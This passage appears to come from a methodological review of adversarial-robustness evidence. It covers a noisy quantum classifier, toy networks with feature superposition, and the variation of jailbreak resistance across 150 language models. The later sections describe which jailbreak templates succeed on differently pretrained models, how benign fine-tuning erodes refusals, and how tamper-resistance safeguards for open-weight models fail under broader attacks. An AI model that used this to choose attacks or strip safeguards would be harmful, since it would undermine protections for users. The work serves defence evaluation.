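
The robustness test used only seven seeds, although the scores varied far more. Filardo used paired t-tests to compare the noiseless classifier, seed by seed, with one trained and tested at γ = 0.30.

| Attack | No noise (%) | γ = 0.30 (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 91.8 | 0.067 |
| 5-step PGD | 69.0 | 79.9 | 0.052 |
| 20-step PGD | 62.4 | 79.0 | 0.044 |
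| 20-step PGD with a limit on Euclidean distance | 59.8 | 68.8 | 0.073 |

The noisy classifier did better on average under all three attacks, but only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. For that row, the gain is 16.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 33 points. The noisy classifier did better on six of the seven seeds. If each seed were a fair coin toss, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 12.5% of the time.

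Filardo considers stability the most reliable benefit of the noise. Under 20-step PGD, the noiseless classifier's accuracy fell below 50% on two of the seven seeds, once to 20%, while the noisy classifier's never did. Those two runs also account for much of the difference in average accuracy, since the other five noiseless runs must have averaged between 73% and 79%, compared with 79.0% for all seven noisy runs.

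The collapse counts are weaker evidence than the t-test. Fisher's exact test asks how often two collapses among 14 runs would divide this unevenly if the noise made no difference. The chance that both would fall in the noiseless group is

(7 × 6)/(14 × 13) ≈ 0.23.

The two-sided p-value, which also counts the opposite split, is about 0.46. None of the seven runs with noise collapsed, but this is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 35%, which is higher than the 29% observed without noise. For p to fall below 0.05, five of the seven noiseless runs would have had to collapse. At the observed rates, reaching that threshold would take about 18 runs per group.

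Filardo repeated the comparison with three seeds on UNSW-NB15, another set of network records. Under 20-step PGD, the noiseless classifier averaged 40.9% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, and the noisy one averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.5. If the runs are independent, the 4.3-point gain has a standard error of about 15 points, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether noise helps or hurts, although Filardo takes it as confirmation that the effect generalises. The results also don't support the claim that the noisy classifier is more stable, since its scores varied slightly more. At least one of the three noisy runs must have fallen below 50%, because their average did.

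An ordinary neural network with adversarial training reached 70.6% on the same data, and one with no defence reached 55.3%, so Filardo claims no advantage over classical defences. It remains unclear whether noise improves this quantum classifier and, if so, how.

### Why a smaller gradient does not stop the attack

In Filardo's theory, each layer of depolarising noise multiplies the input-dependent part of the measurement by 1 − 4γ/3, an effect called contraction. At γ = 0.30 this factor is 0.6, or 0.6³ = 0.216 over three layers. A small change in the input therefore moves the output only about a fifth as far as it would without noise, but this does not by itself show that the classifier is harder to fool.

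But FGSM and the usual form of PGD use only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for two inputs is (0.8, −0.5). Multiplying it by 0.216 gives about (0.17, −0.11), which has the same signs, so the attack changes each input in the same direction and by the same amount.

Noise shrinks the safety margin by the same factor as the attacker's effect on the output, so the smaller effect does not help either. Suppose that, without noise, an attack record produces a measurement 0.30 above the threshold and an attacker can lower it by 0.35, which flips the label. With noise, and with the threshold adjusted to match, the margin is 0.30 × 0.216 ≈ 0.065 and the attacker can lower the measurement by 0.35 × 0.216 ≈ 0.076, so the label still flips.

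Filardo recognises that taking the sign of the gradient cancels the contraction, but suggests that contraction could still help when the attack has a Euclidean limit, because the size of the gradient then matters. A smaller gradient can slow such an attack if its step size depends on the gradient's size. However, uniform contraction does not move the decision boundary, so an attacker who rescales the steps gets the same result as without contraction.

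Filardo instead argues that the robustness comes from training with noise, which leads to different rotation angles and a flatter decision boundary that is harder to attack. If so, adding noise only after training would not help. The 16.6-point gain may therefore be real even though contraction did not cause it. This explanation is plausible, but Filardo reached it mainly by ruling out contraction, and compared only classifiers trained and tested with noise against classifiers trained and tested without it.

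Two further comparisons could test it. Researchers could train with noise, then switch it off and readjust the threshold. If training had reshaped the boundary, much of the robustness should remain. They could also train without noise and stop early, once clean accuracy reaches the noisy classifier's 91.8%. If the classifier stopped early were as robust as the noisy one, fitting the training data less closely would explain the gain without any special role for quantum noise. Because training collapses so often, either comparison would need many more than seven seeds.

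## Toy networks in which the proposed mechanism can be switched off

Repeated runs can show that a defence works, but not why. Testing an explanation requires some networks in which the proposed cause is present and others in which it is absent. Small artificial networks make this possible for superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the network represents, such as evidence that an image shows a cat, and dimensions are the separate numbers a layer can use to store features. Superposition is common in ordinary classifiers. For example, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

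### How interference helps an attacker

Suppose a network stores k features in m dimensions, giving each feature its own direction. If k is at most m, the directions can all be at right angles, so that changing one feature does not affect the reading of another. If k is greater than m, some directions must overlap, so the features interfere.

A toy network can represent four classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog, (−1, 0) for ship and (0, −1) for truck. So its score for cat is the cat evidence minus the ship evidence, and its score for dog is the dog evidence minus the truck evidence. It classifies an input with 0.5 cat evidence and 0.4 dog evidence as cat. If an attacker adds 0.2 ship evidence, the cat score falls to 0.3 and the network's answer changes to dog, although cat still has the most evidence.

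With four dimensions, each class has its own direction, so adding ship evidence leaves the cat score at 0.5. The attacker could make the network answer "dog" only by making the dog evidence larger than the cat evidence, in which case "dog" would be correct.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that real attacks exploit this kind of interference. Its toy classifier receives k groups of numbers, most of them zero, and has to identify the group with the largest sum. It compresses the input x into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and computes the class scores from them, z = W_d h. A known rule determines the correct answer, so the software can recompute it after an attack. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

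The strongest attack on such a network has a simple formula. Let w_cat and w_dog be the rows of W_d that produce the two scores. A perturbation δ changes the dog score relative to the cat score by (w_dog − w_cat) · Wₑδ. For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_dog − w_cat).

In the two-dimensional example, this attack lowers the evidence for cat and truck and raises the evidence for dog and ship, all by the same amount. In four dimensions, it changes only the evidence for cat and dog, so changes to unrelated classes are the sign of interference.

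Stevinson and colleagues compared PGD attacks with the formula, using five seeds for each of three network sizes. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and random perturbations averaged 0. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears. The formula holds for any network of this linear form, whether or not its features overlap, so a close match mainly confirms that PGD found the best direction.

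Removing superposition is a better test. With m equal to k, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested.

### What a replication changed

In 2026, fellows of Second Look Research repeated these experiments. The table gives robust accuracy (%) as reported in the paper, as produced by its released code, and as measured in the replication.

| Dimensions and source | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
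|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2, paper | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| m = 2, released code | 98.6 | 80.1 | 34.3 | 11.4 |
| m = 2, replication | 100 | 79.5 | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| m = 5, paper | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |
| m = 5, released code | 95.0 | 97.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 |
| m = 5, replication | 97.3 | 70.5 | 50.6 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls steeply between k/m = 1 and k/m = 4 in every row, so the direction of the effect is the same despite large differences in protocol, but the individual figures vary. With m = 5 and k/m = 2, robust accuracy was 87.2% in the paper, 97.0% with the released code and 70.5% in the replication. Doubling k/m from 1 to 2 at this width lowered robust accuracy by 4.8 points in the paper and 26.8 in the replication, but raised it by 2 points with the released code.

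The fellows trained their networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think explains the higher scores at m = 2. They also used a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes the restarts, but the released code omits them. The fellows attribute their lower score at m = 5 and k/m = 2 to the stronger attack. Both changes apply to every network in the replication, so the table does not show the effect of each change separately.

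The reported figures don't show how much of the disagreement is training noise, because none includes a spread between runs. The gap of almost 10 points between the paper's result and that of its own code could come from different seeds or from an unrecorded change in settings. If a new defence gained 3 points at m = 5 and k/m = 2, a reader could not interpret the gain without a baseline trained and attacked in exactly the same way.

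The replication also compared PGD's attack directions with random perturbations that happened to fool the network. This is a stricter comparison than using all random perturbations, whose average similarity to the formula is zero. The perturbations that fooled the network had a similarity of 0.64 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.43 with 30 classes in ten and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30. PGD's similarity was 1.00 at all three sizes, so it matched the formula much better, but in the smallest network more than half of the apparent agreement comes with any successful attack. When the fellows set m equal to k, targeted attacks still matched the formula even though they failed to change the network's answer, which confirms that a match is not evidence of superposition.

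### A negative control for defences

These toy networks suggest a test for defences, though it is inferred from the results and is not an established procedure. Suppose researchers say that a defence works by reducing interference. When k is at most m, the network has enough dimensions for every feature, so the defence should have little or no interference to remove. If it still raises robust accuracy, reduced interference is unlikely to be the reason. A gain that changes sign from one set of seeds to the next indicates the noise floor, but one that recurs must have a cause other than noise or reduced interference.

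The gain attributable to the mechanism is the gain with superposition minus the gain without it. If a defence adds 4 points when k/m = 3 and 3 points in the control, only 1 point is attributable to reduced interference. This difference is harder to measure than an ordinary gain because it combines noise from four groups of runs instead of two. With a between-run standard deviation of 2 points and five runs per group, its standard error is 2 × √(4/5), or about 1.8 points. Measuring it as precisely as an ordinary gain requires twice as many runs per group.

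A ceiling effect can make the control useless. In the replication, the undefended network with m = 2 and k/m = 1 already had a robust accuracy of 100%. No defence could have improved it, so a gain of zero would not be evidence about the mechanism. Noise is also smaller near the ceiling. With 1,000 test inputs, the binomial standard error is 0.4 percentage points at 98.7% accuracy and 1.6 at 50%, so a noise floor measured in the control would be too low for the main experiment.

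Raising the attack budget can usually lower an accuracy that is close to 100%, but not in this toy task. If all the class directions are at right angles and equally long, no attack of any size can make the network misclassify an input without changing the correct answer. A useful control would need some other weakness, such as mislabelled training examples, to bring the baseline accuracy well below 100% without a shortage of dimensions.

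Features can also overlap even when a network has enough dimensions to keep them separate. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and placed a narrow layer before the final scores. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the average overlap between class directions was still 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for two dimensions. Networks without the narrow layer had 384 dimensions available, but strong weight decay reduced the number they effectively used from 29 to 6. An experimenter therefore has to measure interference in the control networks rather than assume it is absent.

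Stevinson and colleagues switched off the mechanism but did not test a defence in that setting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) contains the published experiment closest to the full control. Gorton and Lewis applied adversarial training to toy networks at many levels of superposition, including none, but they measured vulnerability relative to the undefended network without superposition and did not analyse the defence's gain without superposition as a control. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used similar logic to study single-step training. When they removed the variety in perturbations that was thought to make random starts effective, robustness did not fall.

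### Other evidence for a mechanism

Robust accuracy falls as k/m rises, a dose-response relationship that supports the proposed mechanism. However, raising k at a fixed m also adds classes, which makes the task harder in other ways. Comparing networks of different widths helps to separate the two effects. Eight classes in two dimensions gave a robust accuracy of 11.1% in the paper and 18.7% in the replication, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% and 70.5%. The network with more classes was far more robust both times, so the number of classes cannot explain the trend.

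Direct intervention is stronger evidence because it changes the proposed cause without changing the rest of the task. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts.

The theory also predicts that an attack on one network should fool another trained from a different seed only if both arrange their features in the same way. When the inputs were independent, networks with different seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When neighbouring classes often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% carried over. The statistical tests compared 45 pairs of networks per condition, but each set of pairs came from only ten networks, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values are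 too small. The difference between 5% and 98% is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on the p-values.

More evidence can come from measuring the interference, the intermediate quantity in the proposed mechanism, in every run. If the mechanism is right, runs with less interference should be more robust, even among runs of the same recipe. Five runs are rarely enough to show this, because the correlation has to exceed 0.88 to reach the usual 5% threshold, compared with 0.44 for 20 runs.

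In image classifiers, the intermediate quantity changed as predicted, but robustness barely changed. Stevinson and colleagues measured how strongly the overlaps between class directions correlated with an attack's side effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less over five seeds. The next table gives accuracy for the same kinds of network, with standard deviations over five seeds. The attack budget was 2/255.

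| Dimensions before the final scores | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 ± 2.2 | 11.5 ± 0.7 |
| 3 | 78.2 ± 1.4 | 12.9 ± 0.7 |
| 5 | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 13.4 ± 0.7 |
| 10 | 89.1 ± 0.9 | 13.8 ± 0.8 |

The increase of 2.3 points from two to ten dimensions is almost five times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. But clean accuracy rose by more than 30 points, which could easily account for it. Of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Reducing interference in the last layer therefore did not make these classifiers robust.

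Stevinson and colleagues take the uniformly low scores as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and the transformers may have had other weaknesses that were easier to exploit, possibly including interference in earlier layers. This distinction matters for defences because one could reduce interference as intended and still gain no robustness, much as noise in the quantum classifier shrank the gradient without stopping the attack.

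### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference makes networks vulnerable, one might expect adversarial training to reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested this in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present. Rare features seldom occur together, so they can overlap with little interference, and superposition increases. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, one at each level of rarity, and then another set with attacked inputs mixed into the training.

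Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. The exception was that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. This fits the formula for the strongest attack. Because there was only one network per level, the trend across all 30 is much better evidence than any single point. Repeated seeds around the dip would show how reliable the dip is.

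Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly in ResNet-18. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than that of an ordinary one, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activity that varies less would also be easier to reconstruct. The comparison also used published networks trained at four attack budgets, so it provides little evidence about variation between seeds.

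Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also do the opposite. They used sparse autoencoders to calculate the number of effective features,

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

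Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% in two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. The main comparison of tasks used three seeds per setting. Larger networks were more likely to gain features, and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the effect grew steadily over four widths (p = 0.004). At standard width, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while some deeper layers gained up to four times as many.

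Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it reduce their features. This would fit Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, because 1,000 ImageNet classes require more capacity than ten CIFAR-10 classes. It does not explain all of Bereska and colleagues' results. For example, some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones, although with three seeds, part of this irregularity could be training noise.

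The finding shows that robust networks do not always have less superposition, but it does not refute the interference mechanism. F counts features without measuring whether their overlaps help an attacker. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks that have the same number of features and each store three classes in two dimensions. An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 leaves class 3's input unchanged in one network but changes it strongly in the other. Bereska and colleagues also changed the training and measured the features, not the reverse, so, as they acknowledge, the causal connection remains open. To support a claim about interference, researchers would need to measure the overlaps an attack can use, not just count features.

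### Whether width itself brings robustness

A wider network has more dimensions, so it needs less superposition, but the extra width could also make it more robust in other ways. The published findings conflict and are based on different numbers of runs.

| Source | Networks compared | Runs | Result for wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Berg and colleagues | Four or five widths on CIFAR-10, more on MNIST | Five seeds | Inputs lie further from the decision boundary, up to a plateau |
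| Chen and colleagues | Ten sizes of each of three architectures | No repeats reported | Fewer errors under attack |
| Stevinson and colleagues | m = 2 and m = 5 at equal k/m | Not reported for this comparison | Less robust at k/m = 1, more robust at 2 to 4 |
| 2026 replication | The same | No spread reported | Less robust at k/m = 1 and 2, equal at 3, more robust at 4 |

von Berg and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier that fits noisy training labels can keep its inputs far from the boundary only if it has many more parameters than training examples. The required number is of the order of n × d, where n is the number of examples and d the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million, before an unknown constant factor. The theorem says that many parameters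 are necessary, not that they are enough.

Their measurements agree with it, but part of the plateau may be an artefact. When no attack succeeded within the largest radius they tried, they recorded that radius as the distance. This happened mostly in the largest networks, so the true distances for those networks may have kept rising.

In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier studies disagreed because some of their attacks had failed. They therefore used both PGD and AutoAttack and checked for common attack failures with detection software, which found none. Larger networks made fewer errors under both attacks. Each score comes from a single run on only 1,000 test images, so the order of neighbouring sizes is uncertain. But the overall trend appeared in all three architectures, so it is unlikely to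 be due to chance.

Neither experiment used adversarial training, so the results may not carry over to defended networks. Chen and colleagues also cite an analysis of linear models in which extra parameters can make a model more robust or more brittle, depending on the setting. The effect of extra capacity also varied in the toy classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that it improves robustness at equal k/m, but in the replication, increasing m from 2 to 5 lowered robust accuracy by 9 points at k/m = 2 and raised it by 11 points at k/m = 4.

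Width may matter by itself, so researchers who test a defence that adds parameters should give the baseline the same number of parameters. Width also complicates the negative control, because raising m removes the need for superposition but makes the network wider. Lowering k instead keeps the width the same but makes the task easier. If a defence's gain disappears under both changes, and neither control is near its ceiling, the two results together make reduced interference a much more credible explanation than either would alone.

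## Jailbreak resistance in 150 language models

Language models take much more compute to retrain than toy networks, and their training has more than one stage. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Pretraining takes far more compute than post-training, so researchers who measure how safety varies between runs have mostly repeated only post-training.

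A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining a model again on the same data, and giving it the same safety training, changes which jailbreaks work on it. So a researcher who tests a defence on several fine-tuned copies of one base model can't assume that the result holds for other base models.

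### 25 data recipes and 75 pretraining runs

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a choice of source texts and how to filter and mix them. For each recipe, Chang and colleagues took three models with 1 billion parameters, which differed only in their pretraining seed. They then post-trained two copies of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, which made 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

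Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A second language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

To compare two models, Chang and colleagues correlated their non-refusal rates across the prompts. The correlation measures whether the same prompts work best on both models, regardless of how often each model refuses. Suppose model A's rates on four prompts are 90, 80, 20 and 10%, and model B's are 80, 70, 10 and 0%. Model B refuses more often on every prompt, but the correlation is 1 because the same prompts work best on both. Model C, with rates of 10, 20, 80 and 90%, has the same average as model A but a correlation of −1 with it.

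### Noise in single answers

The same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

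At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable continuation, but 5 to 12% of prompts still changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this to GPU rounding and to inconsistencies in the judge. At temperature 1, 13 to 24% of prompts changed label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single answer matched the verdict from repeated answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

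These changes matter less for a benchmark's overall score, because they partly cancel. If a quarter of the 876 prompts had an even chance of either label and the rest never changed, one answer per prompt would give a score with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A benchmark with many borderline requests will be noisier than one of the same size with clear-cut requests. In Larsen's experiment, 89% of prompts related to copyright and 22% of prompts about hacking were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label.

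Sampling noise also lowers the correlation between two models, so even two identical models would score below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐρᵦ),

where r is the measured correlation, and ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. They estimated each reliability as 2h/(1 + h), where h is the correlation between the rates from a model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers.

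In the most closely studied data recipe, models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, with reliabilities between 0.936 and 0.951. Dividing 0.930 by 0.944, the middle of that range, gives a corrected correlation of 0.985. Nearly all the apparent disagreement between these models was therefore sampling noise.

### Which prompts break a model

The table shows how much agreement between two models falls when they share less of their training. A template is a fixed text into which an attacker can insert different requests. Its lead over another template is its average non-refusal rate minus the other's, measured on the same model.

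| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts with a rate of at least 90% on one model that also reach 90% on the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.167 to 0.179. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. For the one recipe tested at smaller sizes, the drop from a new pretraining run was slightly larger, at 0.204 with 150 million parameters and 0.211 with 300 million. The drop also hardly changed when Chang and colleagues used different safety examples in post-training.

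The data may have had a small effect partly because every recipe tested comes from one of five source collections or a mixture of them. More dissimilar texts might make a larger difference.

The third column understates the agreement between copies of one pretraining run. A prompt with a true rate of 90% reaches 18 out of 20 only 68% of the time, so even an identical model would often miss the threshold.

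The strongest attack also depends on the pretraining run. Among 91 templates, the one that worked best on a model was also the best on another copy of the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs (interval 55 to 79%). After a new pretraining run on the same data, it remained the best in 27% of pairs (19 to 35%), still far more than the 1% expected from chance. Each template's score is based on 5 to 24 prompts, so near-ties probably explain some of the changes at the top, but they don't explain the reversals of larger leads. A lead of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of pairs with different pretraining runs, compared with 0.05% of pairs with the same run. A defence designed against the strongest jailbreak on one model may therefore target a minor weakness of another.

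Chang and colleagues could identify a model's pretraining run from its non-refusal rates. They took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the other post-trained copies. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of a new pretraining run in only 24 of 50 attempts.

Copies of the same run agreed more closely than different runs, and the judge's mistakes may have exaggerated this difference but did not create it. The judge made many mistakes, putting the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which a human audit lowered to 27.8%. Making the same mistakes on similar answers would inflate the agreement between copies of one run, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's labels. The difference in agreement was 0.156 (interval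 0.036 to 0.294) by their labels, compared with 0.203 by the judge's.

### How often a model breaks

The data recipe matters much more for the overall non-refusal rate. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues divided the variance in this rate among three sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12 to 70% |
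| Pretraining run | 32% | 16 to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11 to 37% |

The intervals are too wide to show that the data recipe matters more than the pretraining run, but both kinds of training noise are clearly present and together account for about half the variance.

On the judge's scale, a single model's rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. The averages of the 25 recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise in one model is about as large as the spread among recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order was reversed in 23.4% of cases relative to the order from all six models per recipe. Sampling noise is only about 0.2 points, because each rate is based on 20 answers to each of 3,212 prompts. Correcting for the judge's errors would roughly halve the figures in points but barely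 change the shares of variance.

Two copies of one pretraining run can therefore be weak against the same jailbreaks but differ in how often they resist them overall. In a separate check on another base model, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues varied only the seed of the last post-training stage. The refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks ranged from 49.9 to 55.6% over three seeds, but the models' rates on individual prompts had a corrected correlation of at least 0.98. If a defence appears to lower the overall jailbreak success rate by 5 points, the post-training seed could be the cause, even if the list of successful jailbreaks looks almost unchanged.

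### Pretraining again from the same seed

The seed explains little of the agreement between copies of one pretraining run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, so each rerun started from identical weights and read the text in the same order. They then post-trained each rerun with four seeds. Across the original and the two reruns, the average correlation between models was 0.844 (interval 0.835 to 0.853). For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run. Reusing the seed therefore recovered only about 18% of the agreement lost in a new run.

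The reruns used different hardware and software from the original, but this was not the main reason their results differed from it. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet their correlation with each other (0.851) was hardly higher than their correlations with the original (0.839 and 0.842). In a separate test of runs with the same seed, nearly all groups of weights differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

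GPU rounding alone can make runs diverge like this, as Summers and Dinneen found on CIFAR-10. Two further pretraining runs each had either the same initial weights as an existing run or the same data order, but not both. Sharing one of these did not measurably raise the correlation above that of runs that differed in both.

The 0.03 advantage on jailbreaks from reusing the seed may be specific to these few runs. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of base models, and the reruns copied only one base model. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed agreed less (0.819) than models with different seeds (0.851).

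Post-training is much more repeatable than pretraining. When Chang and colleagues repeated post-training from the same base model with the same seed, the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999, even though they had changed how the software divided the work among GPUs. Fixing the seed therefore nearly reproduces a model's jailbreak weaknesses when post-training is repeated, but not when pretraining is repeated.

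### Fine-tuning seeds and published safeguards

Users often fine-tune a finished model for their own task, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new training data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case. In the most variable case, it ranged from 73 to 82% across the five seeds.

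This range also includes sampling noise. With one answer per request, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five such scores typically span less than 5 points, so some of the 9-point range probably came from fine-tuning. But this range is the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, so the seed typically has a smaller effect. Fraser and colleagues also found that repeated tests of one fine-tuned model varied more than repeated tests of the original model, so tests of a defence may be noisier after fine-tuning than before.

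As a control, they fine-tuned one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which kept the fine-tuning procedure but removed most of the new content. The harmfulness scores were much lower than with the original answers, again over five seeds. This suggests that the new content, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused most of the loss of safety.

Changing the seed has also changed verdicts on published defences. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) retested two safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Both safeguards were designed to survive such modification. When Qi and colleagues repeated the original tests with other seeds, the published results fell within the range of the new ones, but some runs contradicted the claim that the safeguards held. Small changes in the settings also changed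 the verdicts.

The original test of one safeguard had no randomness, so repeating it exactly reproduced the published figure. The worst run matters more than the average when the claim is that a safeguard withstands every attempt.

In later, broader tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched many settings for each combination of model and attack, and found that current defences of this kind largely failed (*TAMPERBENCH*). Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found that the measured resistance of six defences mostly did not last in longer tests (*A Few Steps Further*).

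### Which stage to repeat

Some defences change pretraining, for example by filtering harmful documents out of the data. The defended and undefended models then have different base models, and extra post-training runs cannot average out the difference between the base models. Chang and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. The next table applies these figures to the average non-refusal rate of one data recipe.

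| Models tested | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One base model, post-trained once | 3.4 |
| One base model, post-trained five times | 2.9 |
| One base model, post-trained any number of times | at least 2.7 |
| Three base models, post-trained once each | 2.0 |
| Five base models, post-trained once each | 1.5 |

Five models from five pretraining runs give about half the standard error of five models from one run. If researchers pretrain the defended and undefended versions once each, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below about 3.9 points, no matter how many times they repeat post-training. The exact values are uncertain because the variance shares have wide intervals.

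Other defences change only post-training, so researchers can post-train the same base model with and without the defence. This cancels much of the base model's influence on the overall rate, but the benefit may still vary between base models. If a defence lowers the non-refusal rate by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between base models, it would raise the rate on about one base model in six. Repeating post-training ten times on one of those base models would measure the increase more precisely, but would not show that the defence helps on average.

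Chang and colleagues did not test a defence, so their results don't show how much a defence's benefit varies in this way. But their results on templates make it risky to assume that it doesn't vary. Repeating only the fine-tuning on one base model therefore supports a claim about that base model, not about the defence in general. That may be enough for a developer who wants to protect one particular model.

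Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs on five different models against five runs on one model. Five runs on one model give a better estimate of fine-tuning noise. One defended and one undefended run on each of five base models would be more informative for a general claim about a defence, because the differences would vary with both the base model and the fine-tuning seed.

Such experiments are rare because they take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours to pretrain one of the 1-billion-parameter models again, and about 30 to post-train one. But researchers can skip pretraining by reusing public base models. Testing a new post-training defence on all three base models of one DataDecide recipe would require post-training three defended and three undefended models, which would take about 180 GPU-hours. That is less than a quarter of the compute needed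 for one new pretraining run, although the result might not hold for larger models.

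## What two, three or five runs can establish

Experiments on defences often compare three runs of each method. Whether three are enough depends on the size of the gain relative to the standard deviation between runs. Three runs per method almost always detect a gain of five standard deviations but miss a gain of one about five times in six. These odds assume that each run's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so they don't apply to training that sometimes collapses.

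### The uncertainty in a difference

Suppose researchers train n networks with a defence and n without it, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of s. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages extends

t · s · √(2/n)

to either side of the measured difference. If the researchers knew the true standard deviation σ, t would be 1.96. But they have to estimate it from the same few runs, so t rises to 4.30 with two runs per method, 2.78 with three and 2.31 with five. The table also gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true difference that a test at the usual 5% threshold would find 80% of the time. The last column shows how well the runs of one method determine its true standard deviation.

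| Runs per method | 95% interval for the difference | Minimum detectable effect | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
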